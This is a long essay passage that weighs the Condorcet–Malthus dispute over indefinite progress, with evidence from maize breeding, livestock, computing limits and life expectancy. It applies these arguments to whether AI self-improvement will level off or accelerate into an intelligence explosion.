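### Whether Condorcet made this mistake

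Condorcet had drawn almost the same distinction. He used the average length of life as his example because it can be expressed in numbers, and he gave "indefinite" two meanings. An indefinite increase could either continue towards a limit that it can never pass and that we cannot locate, or eventually exceed any given figure. He added that we do not know which meaning applies to human improvement.

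Malthus's summary includes both meanings but leaves out Condorcet's admission that he does not know whether a limit exists. The omission matters because that admission shows Condorcet had not inferred that there is no limit. Condorcet's wording was partly to blame. In the 1796 translation, he first describes the bounded case as a continual approach to "an illimitable extent" and only later makes clear that he means a fixed term. Malthus repeated the confusing phrase almost word for word.

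The accusation fits some of Condorcet's bolder sentences better. At the start of *Progress of the Human Mind*, a later English edition of the *Sketch*, he says that nature "has set no term" to the perfection of human faculties and that progress will last as long as the globe does. According to the *Editors' Introduction*, he called the human race "infinitely perfectible" in July 1793.

Even in Condorcet's careful passage, both meanings of "indefinite" assume an increase that never stops, and Malthus was right to attack that assumption. Condorcet thought people were "bound to believe" that average life would lengthen for ever unless some physical upheaval prevented it. He left out the possibility that a quantity rises for a long time, reaches its limit and stays there. Past improvement cannot rule this out, and plant breeders have since seen it happen.

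### A century of selecting maize

In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins began an experiment at the University of Illinois to find out whether breeding could change the composition of maize kernels. *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) describes how Hopkins analysed 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White. He used the most extreme ears to found four lines, which breeders then selected for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. They grew each line in isolation and kept about one ear in five each generation, most recently the best 12 of 60.

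*Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) reported that kernels initially averaged 10.92% protein and 4.70% oil. Ten generations of selection raised protein to 14.26% in the high-protein line and oil to 7.37% in the high-oil line. The table shows the levels in all four lines a century later.

| Line | Starting level | Level reached | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | About 22% in 2000 | No higher in 2010, the last year breeders grew it |
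| Low oil | 4.7% | Too little for the usual method to detect | No progress after generation 76 |
| High protein | 10.9% | About 30% | No upward trend from 1978 to 2017 |
| Low protein | 10.9% | About 4% | No progress after generation 76 |

It is fairly easy to understand why the low lines stopped responding to selection. A kernel's oil content cannot fall below zero, and seeds from both low lines germinated poorly, so the breeders had probably come close to the minimum that a living seed needs. Another line supports this explanation for protein. After 48 generations of selecting for high protein, breeders began selecting some of that maize for low protein instead. Its protein fell to the same level as in the original low line, and then it too stopped responding.

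The high-protein line is harder to interpret. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) concluded that the line had not reached a limit, because trials of its last 33 generations still showed progress. Heller had about a decade more data and found no upward trend over forty years of harvests, but those harvests came from different seasons, and researchers had changed their measuring instruments several times. In 2015 Heller's group grew old and new seed in the same year. The newest maize had more protein than seed from 1964 but less than seed from 2001, though floods had damaged the newest plants most. Protein had therefore probably risen after 1964 and stopped rising by about 2001. Even with yearly measurements, researchers cannot say exactly when the line levelled off.

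They also do not know why it did. Selection does not seem to have used up the inherited differences between plants, since protein still varied as much as ever. When breeders started new lines from generation 100 and selected them for less protein, the levels fell more than twice as fast as in the main line, which was also drifting down in those years. One possible cause is a trade-off inside the kernel. Dudley reports that starch fell from about 33% to 23% of the kernel as protein rose between generations 67 and 99.

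Hopkins could have known in 1896 that protein would never make up more than 100% of a kernel. That limit is as certain as Malthus's claim about the rat, but it would have been just as true if his breeding line had stalled at 12% protein or at 90%.

The maize of 1896 also gave little sign of how far selection could go. Dudley attributes the long rise mainly to many genes with small effects, whose favourable versions were rare at the start. Suppose 50 genes affect oil, each plant has two copies of every gene, and one copy in four is the favourable version. The average plant then has 25 favourable copies out of 100, and almost every plant has between 12 and 38. Nobody would find a plant with all 100 by searching the fields, but breeders can get close to one by combining favourable copies over many generations. By generation 61, the selected lines had average levels of oil and protein outside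 the range of any unselected maize.

Growing conditions also mattered. When the Illinois breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, it nearly doubled the high-protein line's gain, from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points per generation. Richer feeding worked here, although Malthus had supposed that competitive flower growers often tried it without success.

### Predicting where the maize would stop

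Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, tested the predictions breeders would have made by extending the maize's trend lines. At least 9 of the 12 were seriously wrong. But Leng found that an analysis of the parts of the kernel predicted the high-oil line very accurately. Almost all the oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant, so the germ's size is a good guide to the kernel's oil content.

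In 1929, after 28 generations, an earlier researcher named Winter noticed that the variation between ears was widening in the high lines and narrowing in the low ones. According to Dudley, Winter concluded that the low lines were approaching a limit and that the high lines could continue. He was right about both, and the low lines stopped decades later. But his method would have failed later for the high-protein line, because its variation stayed wide after its progress had ended.

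### Chickens, cows and racehorses

Farm animals provide a broader test, though without such a long controlled experiment. In a study published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised three strains of meat chicken on the same feed: one that breeders had left unselected since 1957, one unselected since 1978, and a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks, the strains averaged 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Eight-week weight had therefore risen by slightly more than 3% a year in both periods, with hardly any slowing.

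The chickens did run into the weight problem that Malthus discussed. Fast-growing birds are prone to lameness and heart failure, so breeding companies began selecting for stronger legs and healthier hearts as well as for growth. This relieved part of the constraint but gave breeders more traits to improve at once.

Milk yields have also kept rising. The average American dairy cow gave about 2,400 kilograms of milk in 1950 and nearly 11,000 in 2023, partly because of better feeding and care. In 2009 American breeders began to use genomic selection, which estimates a calf's value from its DNA, so they no longer had to wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk before choosing him. The average age at which bulls fathered the next generation of breeding bulls fell from about seven years to under two and a half, and the rate of genetic gain in milk yield rose by at least half. Genomic selection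 sped up progress, but it didn't show how much further yields could rise.

A plateau in performance can reflect what people are selecting for, and one kind of performance may level off while another keeps improving. Secretariat won the Kentucky Derby in just under two minutes in 1973, and no horse beat that time in the next fifty years. But when Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson analysed more than 600,000 British race times in 2015, they found that horses were still getting faster, mainly over short distances. Only the best horses in longer races seemed to be levelling off, and Sharman and Wilson could not tell whether these horses were near a biological limit or whether breeders had shifted their focus to sprinters.

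### Ceilings in computing

Computing has limits that are at least as firm as Malthus's. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature uses at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly, so they cannot perform unlimited calculations with a fixed supply of energy. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get below this minimum, but nobody has built a practical large-scale reversible computer.

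Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could become about a hundred times better within the present technology, and about a million times better if they approached Landauer's limit. It also estimates that better software could have the same effect as multiplying computing power by about a trillion. These estimates leave out human constraints, such as a decision to slow down.

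The estimated ceiling on software is much less certain than the one for chips. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but no known law determines how many bits a computer must process to make a given discovery. Researchers estimating the software ceiling have to guess the efficiency of the best possible algorithm, which nobody has. Even if their estimate is a million times too high, there would still be room for a millionfold improvement.

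If software efficiency kept tripling every year, it would take about 25 years to use up the trillionfold gain. If it grew tenfold every year, it would take about 12. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of the yearly rate are very uncertain and that much of the progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. In that case, AI developers could run short of good data long before they reach any limit on algorithms.

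Engineers can measure the ceilings of some components. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings in speed, and perfect chip code would add only one more. The limit on chip code therefore doesn't show that AI is almost finished improving, nor does the 700-fold gain show that every part of the system can keep improving.

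A ceiling can also come from the choice of measure. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares a system's reliability, which cannot exceed 100%, with the average time between its failures, which can grow without bound. A system that goes from 99% to 99.9% reliability completes about ten times as many tasks between failures, but on a graph of reliability its progress would seem to be almost over.

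### Why early growth hides the ceiling

In the same August 2026 paper, the philosopher Toby Ord explains how a growth model can be right over a wide range and still fail near a bound. Few researchers who use models in which AI capability rises to infinity expect that to happen. They expect the model to stop matching reality at some point, but it can describe a very large increase before then. Ord illustrates this with the standard equation for growth that levels off, which can be written as:

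rate of improvement = k × A × (1 − A ÷ K)

Here A is the level of capability, k sets the pace of growth and K is the ceiling. When A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and progress stops. The table uses ceilings of 1,000 and one million, and shows the percentage growth rate as a share of what it would be with no ceiling.

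| Capability (A) | Growth rate if the ceiling is 1,000 | Growth rate if the ceiling is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.999% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.95% |
| 900 | 10% | 99.91% |

At a capability of 10, the two growth rates differ by about 1%, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. Published estimates of yearly progress in AI algorithms differ several-fold, so nobody could detect a 1% gap. The gap becomes obvious only once capability is a large fraction of the lower ceiling. Leng's failed trend lines had a similar weakness, because past growth contains little information about a distant limit. Real limits can also take effect more abruptly than this equation implies, with even less warning.

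Ord lists several points at which AI progress might level off. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, and it could not predict every chaotic system. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills. Progress could also stall earlier, because the AI system that starts the process has weaknesses or because systems become too complex to improve, much as Malthus's carnation would become too heavy for its stalk. These limits could be at very different levels of capability, so two intelligence explosions might end at different levels.

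Developers may get past some of these ceilings by changing methods. The Illinois breeders could only recombine the genes already in a closed population, apart from rare mutations. AI researchers can adopt a new chip design, a new kind of model or a new source of data, so a plateau under one method would be weaker evidence of a final limit than a plateau in the maize. Such a plateau would still matter for planning, because finding the next method could take years.

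### What a useful objection would have to name

Malthus's distinction shows that we cannot infer from past progress that AI will improve forever. It does little to undermine the claim that AI will far surpass people, because the limit could be far above human ability. There are reasons to doubt that it is near the human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal, and neither restriction applies to a data centre. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for decades afterwards. Chess cannot show how far AI could go in science or politics, but it does show that machines need not stop improving when they reach the human level.

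To guide a forecast, an objection has to identify which ability will stop improving and why, as Leng did by tracing oil to the germ. It also has to estimate how much improvement remains and explain what change in method could move the limit. The statement about chip code meets all of these conditions, while the claim that intelligence must have a limit somewhere meets none. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, because the chip can do only so many calculations per second, and going beyond that requires a different chip.

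The most interesting objections to rapid AI progress are incomplete. Ord suggests, for example, that AI might level off at tasks where no reliable procedure can grade the answers, even with unlimited computing power, because much recent progress has come from training on answers that a computer can check. Ord identifies which abilities might level off and why, which implies that better grading would move the limit, but doesn't estimate how much improvement is left. Researchers could begin to estimate that by training models further on checkable answers and comparing their gains in mathematics with their gains in work that only experts can judge, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

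## Length of life and the argument from lack of precedent

Condorcet's example of "indefinite" progress was the average length of life. Malthus answered that human life had never shown any lasting tendency to grow longer. Statisticians have since measured life expectancy for two centuries, so we can check this part of their dispute more closely than almost any other. Malthus's reply also closely resembles the modern objection that an intelligence explosion has never happened, so we have no good reason to expect one.

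### Condorcet's two predictions

Condorcet predicted longer lives near the end of the tenth epoch, the last chapter of his *Outlines of an historical view of the progress of the human mind*. He expected them to result from better medicine, more wholesome food, more comfortable housing, exercise without exhaustion, and the end of destitution and enormous wealth. Medicine and a better-ordered society would put a stop to contagious disease, and then to almost every other illness as people discovered its remote causes. Eventually, people would die only from extraordinary accidents or the slow decay of the body.

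Condorcet made two predictions that are easy to confuse. He thought people were bound to believe that the average length of life would keep rising. He also suggested, as a question, that the natural term of life (the age at which someone who had escaped every illness and accident would die) would lengthen.

The average length of life can rise a long way while the natural term stays the same. Suppose a third of all children die at about the age of one, and everyone else lives to 60. The average is then about 40. If medicine saves all those children, the average rises to 60, although no adult lives longer than before.

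### Malthus's appeal to experience

Malthus accepted that the average length of life varied with climate, food and habits. He distinguished this variation from a steady increase, of which he could not find "the smallest permanent symptom" from the earliest ages to his own. He doubted that the natural length of life had increased perceptibly since reliable history began.

Malthus rejected the reply that the world was still young and the change had not had time to appear, because he thought it would put an end to all science. If we may predict a change when there is no sign of it, then a person who says the moon will hit the earth tomorrow is as reasonable as one who says the sun will rise. Newton's theory, which rested on observation, would deserve no more trust than Descartes's guesses. Malthus allowed that God might change the laws of nature in an instant, but denied that anybody could work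 this out beforehand.

This is a serious argument about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Without some rule of this kind, a forecaster can defend any prediction by saying that the signs have not appeared yet. Malthus also said that he would change his mind if given proof that the human race "has made, and is making, a decided progress" towards longer life.

Condorcet had opened the same chapter with the same principle. He wrote that belief in the natural sciences rests only on the constancy of general laws, and he asked why those laws should hold less firmly for human beings. The two men disagreed about what stays constant. Malthus treated the length of life as a fixed fact of nature, like the sunrise, while Condorcet treated it as the result of causes such as disease and hunger, which he expected to change. If smallpox kills people and doctors can prevent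 it, constant laws imply that people will live longer.

People could already estimate the effect of such a change. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that eliminating smallpox would raise the average length of life from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months. Doctors could protect people by deliberately infecting them with a mild case, though this sometimes killed the patient. Edward Jenner published vaccination, a much safer method, in 1798, the same year as the *Essay*.

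Malthus's concession about food also weakened his position. If wholesome food lengthens life, a permanent improvement in people's diet should lengthen it permanently. He ruled that out because, in his theory, population growth would always cancel the gain, so his argument against longer life depended partly on his argument about food.

Lifespans had in fact increased before Malthus wrote, at least among the rich. In 2017 the economic historian Neil Cummins published a study of the ages at which more than 115,000 European nobles died between 800 and 1800. He found that adult nobles had begun to live longer around 1400 and again around 1650. Nobody in 1798 had collected such records, so Malthus could not have known this, but he assumed that because no trend was known, none existed.

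### The average, two centuries later

Life expectancy at birth is the average age that newborns would reach if the death rates in the year of their birth applied throughout their lives. In the 1790s it was about 30 years in France and in the high thirties in England. In France it is now about 83. The world average has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to about 73 now.

Much of this rise came from fewer children dying. In 1800 more than four in ten children worldwide died before age five, and now fewer than four in a hundred do. But older people gained as well. A Swedish woman who reached 65 in 1800 could expect to live about 10 more years, while one who reaches 65 today can expect more than 20.

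Condorcet was also largely right about the causes. Historians still disagree about how much better food, clean water, sewers, housing, vaccines and later antibiotics each contributed, but his short list covers most of these factors. He was too hopeful about contagious disease. Smallpox has been eradicated, but tuberculosis, malaria and newer infections such as HIV still kill large numbers of people.

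The best-known evidence for a steady rise in life expectancy comes from the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel. In 2002 they identified the country where women had the highest life expectancy in each year since 1840. The record rose in a nearly straight line, by about three months per year, from 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000. They also collected the limits on life expectancy that experts had proposed, which were passed on average about five years after publication. In 1928, for example, the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a maximum of 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already passed it.

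### Whether the gains are slowing

The straight line has not continued. Japanese women's life expectancy rose from 84.6 years in 2000 to 87.4 in 2019, before the pandemic, but the old trend would have added almost five years. Women in Hong Kong held the record by then, at about 88, but that was also below the old line.

In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. This contradicts a 2009 forecast by Kaare Christensen, Vaupel and others, who expected most babies born since 2000 in countries with high life expectancy to reach 100 if past progress continued.

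The slowdown occurred partly because preventing nearly all deaths in childhood adds decades to the average length of life but can happen only once. In 2025 José Andrade and two colleagues estimated that more than half of the slowdown between generations came from death rates below the age of five, which have little room left to fall. Further gains have to come from older people. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give a 70-year-old the risk that a 62-year-old used to have, and adults would live about eight years longer. Another eight years would require halving it again. The arithmetic allows this to continue, but each halving means treating heart disease, cancer, dementia and the other causes of death in old age.

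The biologist Steven Austad is more optimistic than Olshansky, and bet him in 2000 that someone then alive would reach 150. Austad expects drugs that slow ageing, and we cannot tell from past death rates whether researchers will find them. Olshansky and his colleagues allowed for this possibility when they called radical life extension implausible in this century unless people learn to slow biological ageing.

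### The oldest people

The maximum length of life has risen far less than the average. Reports of extreme old age in earlier centuries are mostly worthless, but Sweden has good records from the 1860s onwards. In 2000, John Wilmoth and colleagues found from these records that the highest age at death each year had risen from about 101 in the 1860s to about 108 in the 1990s. The longest-lived person on record is Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122. Nobody has lived longer in the 29 years since, although the world now has many more very old people.

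Some studies suggest that the yearly risk of death stops rising at around 105 or 110 and stays near one half. If that is correct, there is no fixed maximum age, but the chance that a 110-year-old reaches 122 is one half to the twelfth power, or about 1 in 4,000. Doubling the number of people who reach 110 would then add only about one year to the age of the oldest person. Other researchers think the risk keeps rising, which would make the record even harder to beat.

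Condorcet was right that the average length of life would rise, and right about the causes, while Malthus was wrong to expect no lasting rise. But Malthus cared most about the natural length of life, and on that question his appeal to experience is still fairly strong. Doctors have removed many causes of early death without doing much to slow ageing, so Condorcet's suggestion about the natural length of life has less support.

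### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes Malthus's argument about AI. He finds "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since I. J. Good described the idea. "No architecture has ever demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement," he writes. When researchers have tried to produce it, the gains have been modest for one or two cycles and then levelled off. People, not models, came up with every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He answers the objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence by saying that sixty years of absence should make us more sceptical.

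The objection has outlived that year. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, was still taking the sceptical side in September 2026.

El Louadi supports his case with two graphs, both weaker than they look. One shows AI improving smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated this curve from the growth in training compute, using a fixed formula that converts compute into performance, instead of plotting measured results. The graph therefore could not have shown an acceleration caused by better algorithms.

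The other compares research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. Spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were scoring around 90% by 2025, so the gains had to shrink regardless of how AI research was progressing.

The observation about cycles that level off is better evidence, because those experiments tested the mechanism itself. It is consistent with the more recent test in which AI agents trying to speed up a small model's training nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

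### How much the starting date matters

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of case. If something has not happened in n years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2). The chance that it happens within the next ten years is 10 ÷ (n + 11).

After sixty years without an intelligence explosion, the rule gives about a 1.6% chance of one in the next year and 14% in the next ten. So the risk is considerable even if the count of years without one is our only evidence. If we start counting in 2023, when chatbots had just become useful for programming, only three years had passed by the end of 2025, and the rule gives 20% for the next year and 71% for the next ten.

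Neither set of numbers is a sensible forecast. They differ so much because the rule wrongly treats all the years it counts as equally informative trials. Good's argument was about machines that can design better machines. No machine could do this in 1985, so both Good and his critics would have predicted no explosion that year, and its absence supports neither side.

The lack of an explosion since 2023 is some evidence against one. Suppose we thought there was a 50% chance that capable AI would lead to an explosion and, if it would, a 20% chance of seeing the start by the end of 2025. Seeing no start by then should lower our estimate from 50% to about 44%. This is the kind of update El Louadi asks for, but it is small.

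Laplace saw the limits of his rule of succession. After applying it to the sunrise, using 5,000 years of recorded history, he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more certain than the count of days could justify. Knowing a cause can also make a count of past cases nearly useless, as it did with smallpox.

### What AI agents did in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how AI agents perform on tasks given to them by the company's researchers. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Results vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

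The 46% success rate is for tasks that people chose, defined and handed over, and researchers probably hand over different tasks as the agents improve. It is also a poor guide to performance on long projects. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and nobody repaired the failures, agents with a 46% success rate would finish about 2% of projects, and agents with a 79% success rate would finish about 31%. Real agents can retry, so these figures are too low, but they show why a large increase in the success rate on short tasks still leaves people with plenty to do.

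Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published another set of measurements in June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code that Claude wrote | A few percent, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code added per engineer per day | The 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
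| How much Claude speeds up a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| How often Claude suggests a better next step than a researcher who was going wrong | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

The eightfold figure counts lines of code, which measure quantity, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Another copy of Claude judged whether the coding tasks had succeeded. Speeding up the training program was a fixed exercise. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster, and the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

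The last row comes closest to measuring judgement, the part of research that people still do. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A model that could see how the session ended then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

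Together, these results suggest that Claude would do worse than the researchers overall. If every decision belonged to one of the two groups, Claude would do better only if more than about two thirds of the researchers' decisions were wrong turns. This comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes results from different models and leaves out ordinary decisions.

### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

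Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but their answers can be badly wrong. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, showed this in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly selected the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

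That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is not a sound basis for judging those of late 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already mentions new data on how AI speeds up programmers. The experiment had also become harder to run, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The trial still matters for how much we trust surveys. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers. Anthropic was arguing that AI had not yet sped up research dangerously, so unreliable surveys can mislead in either direction.

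### An outside measurement of the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, reports the closest thing to the symptom Malthus asked for. A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

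The figure comes from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

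A faster pace doesn't prove that AI caused it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be a little under 1.2. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

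Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Such secrecy also weakens any argument from absence. If AI companies hide their clearest signs of acceleration, the public record will leave out much of what has happened, as the record of human lifespans did in 1798.

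The measurement contradicts the claim that AI progress contains no change of pace. It doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration, which would require the pace to keep rising with staff and chips held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength at 9%, below the 15% threshold for such acceleration. They concluded in September that the loop was not yet strong enough but seemed to be getting stronger.

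### What still has no precedent

Nobody has shown an AI system that repeatedly carries out the whole research cycle without human involvement. Chen and colleagues sort the 1,250 papers in their survey by who or what checks each improvement. In most of them, a program produces the score and a person audits the results. Systems that create, check and apply their own improvements without human review are rare, especially among those that carry out AI research. The survey does not cover companies' unpublished work.

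One experiment came fairly close. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared what they found. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

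It matters a great deal whether the human share of the work shrinks or disappears. Suppose people do 10% of the work in a research project and AI does the other 90% instantly. The project goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI can make it faster, because the human tenth still takes just as long. If people do 5%, the limit is twenty times. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

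Anthropic gives two reasons to expect large gains even if people keep choosing the problems. The first is that great new ideas are rare in AI, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The second is that researchers who hand over that work can direct many more projects at once. Both points suggest that research can speed up for as long as the human share of the work keeps falling, but any given share still caps the speedup. Anthropic also accepts that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce good judgement about which problems matter.

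### When a changed cause defeats the argument

Lack of precedent is good evidence when the past cases and the next one share the causes that produce the result, and when people would have noticed a counterexample. Both conditions hold for the claim that nobody now aged 100 will live to 150. Billions of people have grown old, ageing has worked in much the same way in all of them, and a 150-year-old with reliable proof of age would be famous. If a drug slowed ageing, the claim would no longer meet the first condition, which is why Olshansky made an exception for such a drug.

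Neither condition held for average life in 1798. Inoculation, and then vaccination, had changed one of the causes of early death, and few countries kept the national records that would have revealed a slow rise. For AI, the first condition stopped holding in the last few years, when models became able to write and test research code, so earlier years provide almost no evidence about what such models can do.

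But a changed cause justifies predicting only as much change as that cause can produce. Bernoulli's calculation was a good reason to expect about three more years of life, but not an endless increase. Condorcet predicted an endless increase from causes he could name, without an estimate of how much each would add. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion from a doubled pace at one company makes the same mistake.

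Developers could test the missing step on a small scale by letting agents choose the experiments, judge the results and apply the changes to a small model for fifty rounds. People would give no help and would score each version on tests the agents had never seen. If the gains died out after one or two rounds, as El Louadi says they always have, the lack of precedent would be much stronger evidence of a limit than it is now, because the system would have had a fair chance. If the gains were still growing after fifty rounds, there would be a precedent, though only for a small model and for skills that a test can measure.

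## Whether people hold back growth by choice

The people involved in a process can also decide to slow it long before it reaches a physical limit. Condorcet and Godwin expected people to slow population growth this way, but Malthus, in his best-known argument against Godwin, assumed they would not.

### Godwin's society of equals

In *Political Justice*, Godwin described a society without government, law or force. He blamed institutions for most human vice, and thought that people who reasoned well would voluntarily share goods and labour equally. He calculated that about a twentieth of the English population did the essential farm work, for some ten hours a day. If everyone shared it, half an hour a day each would be enough, and people could spend their leisure improving their minds. He also wanted to abolish marriage, which he considered a kind of property.

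Godwin knew Robert Wallace's objection that such a society would multiply until it ran short of food. Bonar summarises Godwin's answers in *Malthus and his work*. Godwin thought that population tended to regulate itself, since it did not seem to outgrow the food supply when left alone. He also thought the danger was remote, because most of the habitable earth was still uncultivated and could support growing numbers for "myriads of centuries". By then, mind might have gained so much power over the body that people no longer slept or died, and they would stop having children, leaving "a people of men, and not of children". Godwin called this last idea conjecture.

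Malthus replied that the principle that kept population steady was "the grinding law of necessity, misery, and the fear of misery". He answered the claim about myriads of centuries with a thought experiment.

### How the equal society falls apart

In his tenth chapter, Malthus supposed that Godwin's ideal society existed and asked how long it would last. In this society, everyone in Britain lives in a clean, roomy house, mostly in the countryside. War, unhealthy trades and crowded cities have disappeared. People share the farm work and divide the food according to need. Couples stay together only as long as they wish, and it hardly matters how many children a woman has or who their father is, because the community feeds them all.

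Malthus could not imagine a society that would encourage population growth more than Godwin's. Nobody would put off having children for fear of poverty or an unhappy marriage, so he thought the population would double in 25 years, as America's had. He started with seven million people and assumed the same generous harvests as in his general argument. To double the harvest in the first 25 years, people would have to plough up the pastures and almost give up meat. He guessed that they would need to work half the day, rather than the half hour Godwin had estimated. After another 25 years, there would be 28 million people and food for 21 million.

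Malthus thought hunger would then lead some people to pick the corn before it was ripe or hide more than their share, and mothers with large families would no longer receive help. The citizens would call a convention, where they would agree to divide the land and punish theft severely, because few people will improve a field if others can strip it. They would also make each man support his own children, which would bring back marriage. Everything would already have an owner by the time later children were born, and those who inherited nothing would have to work for landowners. Malthus thought Godwin's system could not survive thirty years.

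Malthus's reply was clever because Godwin had blamed property and marriage for human misery. Malthus imagined a society without these or any other bad institutions, and tried to show that misery would bring them back.

Malthus stated the premise that sexual desire would stay the same, but his argument also required desire to keep producing large families. If a generation lasts 28 years, a population that doubles every 25 years needs each couple to raise about 4.3 children to adulthood. At three children per couple, it doubles every 48 years, which only postpones the shortage. At two, it stops growing and the convention is never needed. Malthus offered evidence that desire had not weakened in thousands of years, but this does not show that reasonable people could never reduce their families from 4.3 children to two.

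### Replies from Condorcet, Godwin and Hazlitt

Condorcet had already treated sexual desire and the number of births as separate matters. He predicted that once superstition lost its hold on morality, people would have fewer children out of duty to those children, but he did not say how. Malthus took him to mean either promiscuity, which Malthus believed would prevent births, or "something else as unnatural". He objected on moral grounds that such a remedy would destroy the virtue that reformers wanted to promote, but he did not argue that birth control would fail to work.

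More than twenty replies to the *Essay* appeared between 1798 and 1803, according to Bonar. Godwin replied in 1801 in a pamphlet that also answered a sermon by the clergyman Samuel Parr and several other critics. He accepted Malthus's two ratios and praised him for adding to economic knowledge. But he pointed out that prudence and pride already led many people in England to marry late or not at all, and he saw no reason why people in a wiser and more equal society would be less careful.

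Malthus answered in later editions that prudence depends on who pays for the children. An English labourer put off marriage because he would have to feed his own family. In Godwin's society, a couple who had a sixth child would share the cost with seven million people. Even if they understood the danger, they would gain almost nothing by holding back alone. In 1817, writing about Robert Owen's plans for communal villages, Malthus argued that a system of equality could prevent overpopulation only by means far crueller than private property.

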